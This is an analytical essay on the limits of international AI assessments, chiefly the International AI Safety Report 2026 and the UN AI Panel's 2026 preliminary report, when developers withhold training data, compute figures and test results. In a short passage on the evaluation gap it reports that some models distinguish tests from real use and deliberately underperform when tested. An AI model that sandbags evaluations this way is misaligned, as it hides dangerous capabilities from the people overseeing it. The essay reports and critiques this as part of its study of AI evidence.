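# How far international expert assessments can summarise frontier AI capabilities when developers withhold model data

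## What an international AI assessment is and what developers keep back

An international scientific assessment is a report in which experts from many countries weigh the existing research on a subject and tell governments what conclusions it supports. Governments already use such reports on climate change, biodiversity and the ozone layer, but they are new for artificial intelligence (AI). At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a report on the science of advanced AI and its risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, the same month the UN General Assembly appointed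 its own panel.

These reports cover general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and especially frontier AI, the most capable of them at a given time. The few companies that build frontier systems know what went into a model, how it performed in internal tests and how customers have used it, but they publish only part of this. Bengio and colleagues call this gap between developers and outsiders an information asymmetry. Rival climate laboratories can each sample the atmosphere, but nobody outside OpenAI can sample the training data of GPT-5, a model the company released in 2025.

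### How an assessment differs from an experiment, an inspection and a survey

The access a group of experts can expect depends on its job. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) assigned expert consensus, safety research and monitoring of compliance to separate institutions. The research body would have computing resources and access to advanced models. The monitoring body could conduct audits and issue licences, and the paper mentions inspections of large data centres as a more intrusive possibility. The consensus body, modelled on the climate and biodiversity panels, would convene experts to assess a topic but would have no right to enter any facility.

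An experiment produces a new observation, which assessors then have to compare with other findings. Bengio and colleagues cite some studies in which programmers with an AI assistant finished certain tasks 20 to 30% sooner, and another in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was helping. An opinion survey of those experienced programmers would have wrongly suggested that AI sped them up. With conflicting results and no new trial of their own, the assessors called the evidence on how AI augments human capabilities inconclusive.

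The assessment uses surveys as one kind of evidence. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues use for their outlook to 2030, researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon compress six years of progress (2018 to 2024) into two. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among "superforecasters", who are skilled generalists. These figures are informed opinions, and no test of an existing system could confirm either.

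Unlike a regulator's inspector with the legal power to demand files, assessors have to rely on published material. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) observed that the interim report drew on published sources and had no mechanism for taking in proprietary or classified data. They added that emphasising peer-reviewed research serves rigour but excludes the most current information, which the companies hold. The interim report did admit papers that no journal had reviewed, since much of the important work in the field appears that way. This gives assessors more to read, but they must do the vetting that a journal's referees would otherwise have done, and they still have no access to companies' files.

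Assessors also do not give advice. Pouget and colleagues say assessments should ideally be policy-relevant and policy-neutral, meaning that experts address the matters governments must decide but leave the decisions to them.

### What a developer holds

Much of the public evidence about what a model can do comes from benchmark scores and system cards. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems, usually a fixed set of tasks with a numerical score. GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level science questions. A system card is a developer's report on its tests and safety measures for a model it releases. Outsiders can often run a public benchmark themselves once they can use the model, but with a system card they depend much more on the developer, who ran the tests and chose what to report.

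*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose. They disclosed least about training data, training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training a model), how their models are used after release, and the effects of that use.

| What the developer holds | Capability claim it bears on | What usually becomes public |
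|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether a test score reflects skill or memorised answers; whether a model has learned hazardous material | A limited description of sources and processing |
| Training compute | Whether progress comes from larger training runs or better methods; forecasts that extend the trend | Seldom a figure from the developer; outsiders publish estimates |
| Architecture (the model's internal design) | Why one model outperforms another, and at what cost | A good deal for models that anyone can download; for the rest, little beyond the general type |
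| Internal test results | Whether a model can do something dangerous | Selected results in a system card |
| Prompts and tools used in tests | How high a score could go; whether others can repeat it | Often too little detail to repeat the test |
| Usage and incident records | Whether systems succeed, fail or assist crime in real use | Occasional company reports |
| Models not yet released | Where the frontier stands | Sometimes an announcement, otherwise little before release |

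Secrecy about training data can make published benchmark scores hard to interpret. If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, a problem known as data contamination, a model can score well by recalling the answers. Most developers do not track or disclose this contamination, according to Bengio and colleagues, and Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of a score comes from recall.

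Prompts and tools can produce the opposite error and make a model look weaker than it is. Developers surround a model with extra software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan, browse the web or keep notes. They can also let it use more computing power on each answer. These choices change scores a great deal. Models became abruptly better at adding large numbers, for example, once researchers prompted them to work step by step. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues think it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given dangerous task. A model may fail a test only because the tester prompted it badly, and an outsider who has the score without the prompt cannot judge whether that happened.

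Outsiders see only a selection of developers' records of use. Bengio and colleagues draw on AI companies' security analyses for evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks. These analyses cover the cases that a company detected and chose to describe, so outsiders cannot work out what share of all misuse they represent. The European Union and California now have rules on reporting serious incidents, but the rules are too recent for anyone to know how much information they will add.

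Unreleased models limit every statement about the frontier, because leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Because OpenAI had not released the model, outside mathematicians could read about its score but could not test it on other problems.

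Developers appear to be disclosing less, as the index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because Wan and colleagues changed many of their indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies clearly stopped sharing information they had disclosed before. For example, AI21 Labs gave a training compute figure in 2024 (6 × 10²³ operations) and none in 2025.

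### Why companies withhold

Bengio and colleagues accept that companies can have legitimate reasons for withholding their training data, and name intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security. The worry about competitors has a technical basis. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. If a rival can learn that much from a model's answers, it could presumably learn more from knowing how the model was trained. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that firms may restrict access to their models to prevent imitation.

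Developers also keep information back because they fear misuse. Ho and colleagues raise this concern about exports, noting that developers may be unwilling to supply countries whose rules are unsuitable, partly because they worry about enabling misuse. The same worry applies to publication, most clearly for tests of dangerous capabilities, in which the tester may have to give the model some of the tasks involved in developing a weapon. A complete record of such a test, including the model's best answers, could help someone build that weapon.

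Bengio and colleagues point out that nondisclosure can also conceal problematic practices, such as using copyrighted or unlicensed data. An outside assessor who finds a result missing from a system card cannot tell whether the company is protecting a trade secret, withholding hazardous information or hiding something embarrassing.

Commercial pressure may not force companies to keep all of this secret. In the 2025 index IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly reflects how much a company prioritises it. That inference is weaker for frontier developers, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. IBM's score is evidence that a company can publish this much and stay in business, but it doesn't show that a company could do so while racing to build the most capable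 model.

### Withheld and unknown

Information is withheld when a developer has it but does not publish it, and unknown when nobody has it, including the developer. For example, OpenAI knows how much compute it used for GPT-5 but has not published the figure, so Bengio and colleagues can write only that the company likely used less than for its earlier model GPT-4.5. What a model will be able to do is often unknown before it is trained, because some capabilities arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the set-up.

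It matters whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it yet, because the remedies differ. The next assessment could include the compute figure if a law required OpenAI to disclose it or the company chose to, but questions the company hasn't yet answered itself require more research. If assessors write "evidence is limited" in both cases, a government can't tell whether to ask for documents or fund research.

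Outsiders cannot always tell whether a developer is withholding information or does not have it. A developer that publishes no contamination results may have measured contamination and kept the results to itself, or it may never have checked, even though it could. Withholding training data can also prolong gaps in knowledge, because researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of that data give rise to particular capabilities, and those who cannot see it are badly placed to study the question.

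### The evaluation gap, the evidence dilemma and the cut-off

Much of what remains unknown concerns the tests. Test results do not reliably predict how a system performs, or what risk it poses, in real use, a problem called the evaluation gap. Some benchmarks do not measure the skill they are named for, because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Others measure the skill under conditions much tidier than a workplace. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

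Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when tested. Scores can therefore exaggerate how useful a system is and understate how dangerous it is. Developers face the same problem, so if they published every internal result, assessors would have many more scores but would still have to work out what those scores predict.

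The evidence dilemma is the choice policymakers face between acting on weak evidence, which may produce useless or harmful rules, and waiting while harm may occur. Bengio and colleagues attribute it both to gaps in scientific understanding and to information asymmetries. Developers could therefore relieve part of the dilemma by sharing more information, though it is hard to say how much without seeing what they hold.

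Each international AI assessment has an evidence cut-off, the date after which its writers consider no new publications. The 2026 International AI Safety Report draws on evidence published before December 2025 and appeared about two months later, on 3 February 2026. The full lag is longer, because a paper published in November describes earlier tests, often on models that their developers have since replaced. Bengio and colleagues themselves call reviews of this kind "static snapshots", while the best systems improve significantly from month to month. If a company publishes a withheld result a week after the cut-off, it cannot appear in the assessment until the next edition.

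### Questions to put to each case

When a panel draws a conclusion without access to all the evidence, readers should ask what it could see. The panel may have had access to the model, the developer's raw results, a system card or only an announcement. A panel that has read only the announcement can report that the company claims a result, but should not go much further.

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any source that was published by a for-profit AI company or has more than half its authors at one. Two of the three sources behind their figure of a 20 to 30% programming speedup have the asterisk, while the study that found a slowdown does not. The higher figure may well be right for the tasks in question, but readers should know who had an interest in it.

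The age of the evidence also matters. The date of each test and the model tested are more informative than the assessment's publication date.

How firmly the assessors worded the result also matters. "The system cannot do this", "the system did not do this in the tests we know of" and "we found no public evidence that it can" are three different claims, and a panel with partial access can seldom support the strongest. Without the word "likely", for example, the sentence about the compute behind GPT-5 would state as fact something that only OpenAI was in a position to know.

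## The International AI Safety Report 2026

The 2026 Report is the second full edition in a series that began in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, with an interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). The 75 experts who contributed to the interim report included an advisory panel, to which 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated a member. The panel commented first on the scope and later on a full draft. Bengio warned that research on general-purpose AI was "not yet settled science" and that the contributors still disagreed on several questions, some of them major.

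The first full edition, which involved 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Its writers added shorter Key Updates before the next edition because they thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Transformer's interview with the chair.

For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, and left broader social concerns to other assessments such as the UN Panel's. The narrower scope probably made them more dependent on companies, because developers hold much of the evidence about the newest capabilities, whereas outsiders can test a released chatbot for bias.

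### Who wrote it and who had the last word

According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026), the British government commissioned the 2026 Report, and a secretariat within the UK AI Security Institute provides operational support. Staff at Mila, a Montreal research institute where Bengio is scientific adviser, share the secretariat's work. The AI Security Institute is a government body that also tests frontier models, sometimes before release. The secretariat therefore has colleagues with confidential access to models, although the office gives the institute no role in writing the report.

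Planning ran from February to July 2025. The writing team had 34 members: Bengio, two lead writers (Stephen Clare, who is independent, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria), three chapter leads and 28 others. They work mostly at universities, research institutes and think tanks, and none lists a frontier model developer as an employer.

The writers first sent early drafts to outside specialists in each subject. They then combined the chapters into a single draft and sent it to companies and civil society organisations, the Expert Advisory Panel of government and international nominees, and 24 senior advisers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and chair reviewed the comments and adopted those they considered appropriate.

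Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave only technical feedback and that the writing team jointly had full discretion over the 2026 Report's content, so no reviewer could veto a sentence. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. A government that dislikes a finding in the 2026 Report can complain but can't hold up publication, and it also hasn't committed itself to the finding. The chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the document, but Bengio and colleagues don't explain how the team would have settled a dispute between him and the other writers.

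The figure of over 100 experts in the foreword and press release includes writers, nominees and advisers. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues describe the "writing team" as including over 100 experts, but their account of the process puts it at just over 30, so most of the experts advised on the text rather than writing it.

Bengio has warned for years that AI may threaten humanity's existence, which could raise doubts about his impartiality as chair. He has tried to keep his roles as researcher and chair separate. In the interview with Transformer, he spoke as a researcher, not as chair, when he said that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement. He was less guarded about the findings, saying that the slow progress in managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". The 2026 Report makes no policy recommendations.

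### The missing American nominee

The United States is not on the published list of countries that nominated panel members. In 2024 its member was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce, and the January 2025 edition also named that department. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), on Bengio's website, reports 29 nominating countries, plus the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). All 29 had nominated someone for the interim report, so the United States is the only country to have left since the 2024 panel.

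Bengio confirmed at the launch that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision. It is unclear whether the American government objected to the content or was withdrawing from international commitments more generally, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

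The American government didn't sign the report, but this probably did little harm to the text. At least ten of the writers work at American universities or think tanks, and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. The political loss may be greater, because almost two thirds of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States, according to a count by the research organisation Epoch AI that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. If an assessment concludes that developers disclose too little, the American government is in the best position to act.

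### Company evidence and the asterisk

Bengio and colleagues mark industry-affiliated references with an asterisk but don't total them. I counted the sources cited in section 1.2 of the 2026 Report, which describes current capabilities, using the asterisks in the running text and captions. Of the 88 different sources, 32 (36%) are industry-affiliated. The share is higher in passages about what AI can do (14 of 33 sources) than in passages about what it does badly (8 of 30).

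The International AI Safety Report 2026 relies on companies most in the paragraph that gives its main results. That paragraph reports that leading systems score over 90% on undergraduate-level examinations and over 80% on the science benchmark GPQA, and that AI can generate photorealistic images and high-definition video. Nine of the paragraph's ten sources have an asterisk, which marks them as company sources. The GPQA figure, for example, comes from Google DeepMind's report on its own Gemini 2.5 models. The figure could still be accurate, and outsiders can check it by running GPQA on a released model. Bengio and colleagues also print a chart of scores from Epoch AI next to the paragraph. A chapter on capabilities that had only the nine company sources would be harder to defend.

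An asterisk marks a source as industry-affiliated but doesn't show in which direction that affiliation might bias its findings. Companies want their models to look capable, but they also publish unflattering results. For example, Bengio and colleagues rely on an industry-affiliated paper for the finding that models do significantly worse on maths problems that include irrelevant information.

The rule also misses some company influence, since it depends only on who published a source and where most of its authors work. A paper with three company authors out of seven gets no asterisk, and neither does an outside article that repeats a company's announcement. The source for the gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad has no asterisk, although the models belonged to Google DeepMind and OpenAI and outsiders could not use OpenAI's model.

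The International AI Safety Report 2026 does not mark its writers' own interests. Its charts of benchmark scores, training compute, company revenue and training costs all come from Epoch AI, where one of the writers, Anson Ho, works. Expert panels can hardly avoid such overlaps, because they recruit people for the research they have done. Still, on several questions where companies publish nothing, the report relies on estimates from a single outside organisation, and a member of that organisation helped to write the report.

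Bengio and colleagues do not say whether the writers received unpublished data from developers. They describe their evidence as published, and the process they describe has no step for companies to submit confidential results. Companies appear in it only as reviewers. A company reviewer might have told the writers privately that a number was wrong, and the writers could then have changed or deleted it without citing anything. Readers could not detect such a correction.

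The sentence on GPT-5's training compute suggests that the writers had no special access, at least on that point. OpenAI reviewed the draft, but the published text gives only the hedged comparison with GPT-4.5 and cites an outside source for it. OpenAI's reviewers may have passed over the sentence or declined to help with it. Either way, asking a developer to comment on a draft is a much weaker way to get the number than requesting it directly.

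### Companies as reviewers

The report's 18 industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies build the systems the report assesses, publish much of the evidence about them and comment on the conclusions before publication. A critic could reasonably call this a conflict of interest at every stage.

The review procedure partly addresses the concern that AI companies could soften the report through their comments. About 30 civil society organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, also reviewed it, and the writers could reject any reviewer's comments. Company review also has a practical benefit, because a company's engineers can spot technical mistakes about their own model that nobody else would notice. The companies don't appear to have softened the final text much. It states that secrecy about training data can conceal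 the use of unlicensed material and that competition may push companies to put speed ahead of safety.

The 2026 Report names the organisations that reviewed it but does not publish their comments or the writers' responses, so readers can't check how far the comments changed the text. Only the people involved would know if a company had persuaded the writers to change "will" to "may". Publishing the comments would take little effort and would largely fix this.

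The more serious bias arises earlier, when a company decides which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs 20 internal tests and describes 12 of them in a system card. An honest review can make the account of those 12 more accurate, but it won't add the other eight. Excluding companies from the review wouldn't solve this problem, and the assessment would lose their corrections.

The list also omits xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, although Bengio and colleagues use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba as examples of general-purpose AI. They don't say whether they invited these companies.

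### What the writers say about their own limits

Section 3.1 of the 2026 Report sorts the obstacles to managing AI risks into four categories: gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. The first two closely match the distinction between unknown and withheld information. Bengio and colleagues stress that solving one would not solve the other. Even if scientists fully understood how models work, policymakers would still lack the information developers withhold.

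Cost also makes developers' results hard to verify. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. If this continues, the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. In most sciences, researchers can check a doubtful result by repeating the experiment, but no university can afford to repeat a frontier training run. Outsiders would therefore have to take some of a developer's claims on trust even if it published its complete training method.

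Elsewhere the report does not separate the two kinds of gap. Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency (how much less compute a model needs for the same performance) improves two to six times a year, and they attribute the wide range to "limited data" on matters such as training efficiency and changes in architecture. Developers must hold much of that data, since they run the training, but the passage doesn't mention this. Over four years, a twofold yearly gain reduces the compute needed by a factor of 16, and a sixfold gain by a factor of about 1,300. Yet Bengio and colleagues associate the upper end of the range with a reduction of 10 to 100 times by 2030, which fits a yearly gain of two or three times much better than six, and none of the reviewers seems to have noticed the mismatch.

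The International AI Safety Report 2026 acknowledges that its account will date quickly. It says that no comprehensive, continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities exists, and it counts itself among the static snapshots. There is also no agreed way to classify capabilities, so two snapshots may divide the subject differently. The report's December 2025 cut-off was not quite strict, since it cites a DeepSeek paper from that month and an OECD analysis dated 2026, on which its writers had collaborated.

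The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes by listing the gaps that limit what "any current assessment can confidently claim": the evaluation gap, the unpredictability of new capabilities, the scarcity of systematic data on harm for most risks, and doubt about whether today's safeguards will work on more capable models. The list omits developers' secrecy, although section 3.1 gives it a separate category. A minister who read only the conclusion would think that more research was the whole remedy, but companies could partly fill some of these gaps, such as the lack of data on misuse, from their own records.

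### Scenarios, forecasts and the word "likely"

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found little expert consensus on how fast AI will progress, so it uses four scenarios for 2030 instead of a single prediction. The OECD developed these scenarios from expert views and published evidence.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What could bring it about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need substantial help | Diminishing returns from larger training runs, scarce compute or a fall in investment | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off at about 500 knots |
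| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can use a computer, but can't robustly learn new skills | Present methods keep improving, but more slowly | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks in digital environments under high-level direction | Compute and data keep growing, and developers overcome limits such as poor learning on the job | Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on chips |
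| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | Algorithmic breakthroughs, with AI itself contributing more and more to AI development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give none a probability. This honestly reflects the disagreement, but it gives governments little basis for choosing between preparations. The scenarios cover nearly everything that could happen, from a halt in progress to systems that outperform people, so almost no outcome in 2030 could show the analysis to be wrong.

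Numerical forecasts are more informative because they can be proved wrong. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and superforecasters, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by 2027. The corresponding figure for 2030 was 75%. GPT-5 had scored about 25% on the benchmark when the 2026 Report was being prepared. The institute has since said that its median expert appears to underestimate progress substantially.

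Conditional forecasts can also show why forecasters disagree. In the pilot study on a sudden acceleration of AI progress, the superforecasters' initial estimate was 8% and the AI forecasting experts' was 20%. When the question assumed that AI already did better than human researchers on month-long projects, the forecasters' estimate rose to 18%. Bengio and colleagues presumably mean the superforecasters here, since the experts started at 20%. The superforecasters seem to doubt mainly that AI will reach that level soon, because their estimate is close to the experts' original one when they assume it has.

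The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses ordinary words to describe how certain its own conclusions are. Neither its account of its method nor its glossary defines a formal confidence scale like the IPCC's, in which each term stands for a fixed range of probability. The report states that the largest training runs have "likely" passed 10²⁶ operations and that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. The first is an estimate of something that has already happened, and the second is a prediction about entire economies. Readers can't tell from the word "likely" whether one claim is, for example, 95% certain and the other 65%.

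Bengio and colleagues use the phrase "most experts agree" to introduce five things that AI could do in late 2025, such as writing code for narrow tasks, and five that it could not, such as carrying out multi-day projects independently. They cite no survey for either list. The phrase presumably reports the contributors' own judgement, which is useful, but a reader might think that experts had been polled.

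"Cannot" is also a strong word, given that Bengio and colleagues say in the same section that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something. The word may do little harm when applied to everyday work, since millions of users would notice if a chatbot could suddenly run a week-long project, but it is riskier when applied to dangerous capabilities. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues state that "current systems" lack the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI operates outside anyone's control. In the next sentence they warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. They also acknowledge that companies have stronger systems in-house. The evidence they describe supports the narrower claim that nobody had publicly shown such capabilities in a system outsiders could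 examine.

Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, with a success rate of 80%. In its press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced that AI had become able to complete some tasks of "multiple hours". Both statements have support, but the best systems succeed at the longer tasks only half the time. The office left out that success rate, so someone who read only the release would have a much higher estimate of what AI can be trusted to do than someone who read the report.

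### Agreement on broad findings

Bengio and colleagues report "a high degree of convergence" among the contributors on three core findings: capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and risk management is improving but insufficient. They say the contributors differ on how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards will be adequate.

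The agreement is easier to reach than it sounds because all three findings describe the present or the recent past, and two of them only compare it with what came before. A contributor who expects progress to stall in 2027 and one who expects AI to automate its own development can both accept that capabilities have beaten expectations so far, yet they would give a government opposite advice on how urgently to act. Contributors can also agree that safeguards are insufficient now while disagreeing about whether better ones will arrive in time.

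The International AI Safety Report 2026 sets out experts' disagreements in the same paragraph as their agreement, and its chapter on capabilities identifies several specific disputes. Experts disagree, for example, on whether gains in mathematics and programming will carry over to fields such as law, and on whether shortages of energy and good data will force developers to change their methods. Their agreement on present capabilities is also useful, because people in the field dispute even those. A government that hears conflicting claims from companies and sceptics can at least learn that a broad group of specialists regards the recent gains as real.

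The 2026 Report does not show how its contributors' views divide. "Experts disagree" could describe an even split or a single dissenter, and it doesn't show whether the people who know most about a subject tend towards one view. The interim report had a section headed "Differing views", but the 2026 Report's contents list has no equivalent. Its disclaimer says that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government, so a contributor can consider the document a fair summary and still reject particular sentences in it. An anonymous poll of the writers and advisers on pace, severity and the adequacy of safeguards would have shown governments how much disagreement underlies the three findings, without requiring data from any company.

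## The UN scientific panel's preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a new UN body, elected Yoshua Bengio co-chair at its first meeting on 3 March 2026. Bengio had also led the International AI Safety Report 2026, published a month earlier. The other co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The UN Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The preliminary report covers many more subjects than the International AI Safety Report 2026 but includes less on what frontier systems can do.

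### Mandate and members

The UN General Assembly created the Panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the Panel to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel can also write thematic briefs when it sees a need. It works from existing research, and military AI is outside its remit.

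An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 people, and the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the official UN record. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The members' three-year terms run until 11 February 2029.

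An American diplomat called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" (Star Tribune, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*). The experts had not yet met or written anything, so she was objecting to the UN's role. China, Russia and America's European allies all voted in favour. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel in a personal capacity, but the US government, which has the most influence over frontier developers, now formally supports neither international assessment.

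Candidates for the panel had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. This rule doesn't exclude people with conflicts, and the General Assembly did not require anyone to publish the disclosures. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. One of them is Joëlle Barral, whom The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* identifies as an executive at Google DeepMind. Another member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud, as Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes.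 The four can't outvote the other 36, and they probably understand frontier development better than most of their colleagues. But the preliminary report lists only members' names and countries, so people reading its passages on Google's and Alibaba's models would not learn from it that one member works for Google and another founded Alibaba Cloud.

### What four months allowed

After first meeting online, the members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 virtual ones over the next 120 days. They finished in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. For comparison, Oweke puts the assessment cycle at six to seven years for the climate panel, the IPCC, and three years for its biodiversity counterpart.

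The members also had to decide how to select evidence, review drafts and resolve disagreements, because the negotiators had settled on a vague resolution that did not specify these procedures. Developing countries had wanted governments to guide the Panel's administration and play a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

The UN Panel credits the whole report to all 40 members and does not say who drafted which chapter. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit it, and answered to the Panel on content. Nine officials from UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, served as rapporteurs, but the Panel does not explain what they did. According to the Panel's FAQ, the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings.

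The Panel describes no outside review. It calls the preliminary report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so that consultation had not yet happened when governments received the text. The resolution lets members consult experts informally, so some may have shown passages to colleagues. But the preliminary report apparently did not go through successive rounds of comment from specialists, companies and civil society, as the 2026 Report did.

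The report has the kind of mistakes that reviewers catch. In the executive summary, the UN Panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, covers only the United States, and is measured from 1940. In the disclaimer, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

The Panel makes a more serious error about AI's contribution to its own development. It writes that "AI developers" reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but its only source is a blog post about Google by the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The Panel generalises one company's statement about itself to the industry, then uses it to support an argument that AI progress may be self-reinforcing.

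The Panel states no cut-off date for evidence and promises only the best evidence available "at the time of publication". The report's references run to at least 1 June 2026, a month before its release, so its newest evidence was more recent at publication than the 2026 Report's was. But readers can't tell whether a missing result from May came too late or whether the members overlooked it or thought it weak.

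### What the Panel says frontier systems can do

The chapter on AI science and trajectories takes up four pages, including charts and a box on how language models work. Its main finding is that AI has moved from recognising patterns towards "active reasoning and autonomous action". The Panel adds that capabilities are improving as fast as before and perhaps faster.

Two charts support the point about speed. The first shows Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 benchmarks into a single scale. The best score rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. The second shows the length of the software and research tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length used to double every 6.6 months and has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024.

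The UN Panel lists what AI systems can do in the executive summary and the second part of the report, not in the chapter. It says leading systems can converse fluently, write working code, reason at expert level in mathematics and science, and generate images, audio and video. It says they remain weak at complex projects with many steps, dealing with the physical world, getting facts right and working in many languages.

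Benchmark scores can change substantially within a few months. The best models answer about 95% of the questions in the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, whereas the 2026 Report gave leading systems a score of over 80% on GPQA. The Panel reports 88% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, compared with about 25% for GPT-5 in the 2026 Report, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel doesn't name the models behind its scores, so readers can't check whether outsiders had access to those models.

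Results on AI research are older. In RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents did better than human researchers when both had up to two hours but were less successful over eight hours. The Panel points out that systems have improved since those tests and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a sensible way to use outdated evidence, as long as readers remember that the floor is for performance on the test, not in a working laboratory.

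The chapter on AI science cites seven numbered sources, none of them published by an AI company. Three are from Epoch AI, and one is from METR, the non-profit that measures task lengths. One is a survey of researchers' expectations by the AI Alliance Network. Panel members co-wrote the other two.

One of those two is a 2021 paper whose authors include Bengio and another member, Bernhard Schölkopf. The report cites it for the claim that the field is moving from prediction towards "world models", systems that learn by acting and can simulate what might happen next. The paper can explain why researchers might want such systems, but it can't show where the field was heading in 2026. Outside reviewers would probably have asked for a newer source.

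The Panel's forecasts have even less support. It expects larger models and early agents in the short term, networks of agents and AI-driven robots in the medium term, and "self-improving agents" with "exponential acceleration" in the long term. It gives no years, probabilities or sources for any of these predictions. The 2026 Report at least included a scenario in which progress stalls, while the Panel describes a single path and mentions shortages of energy and good data only as obstacles along it.

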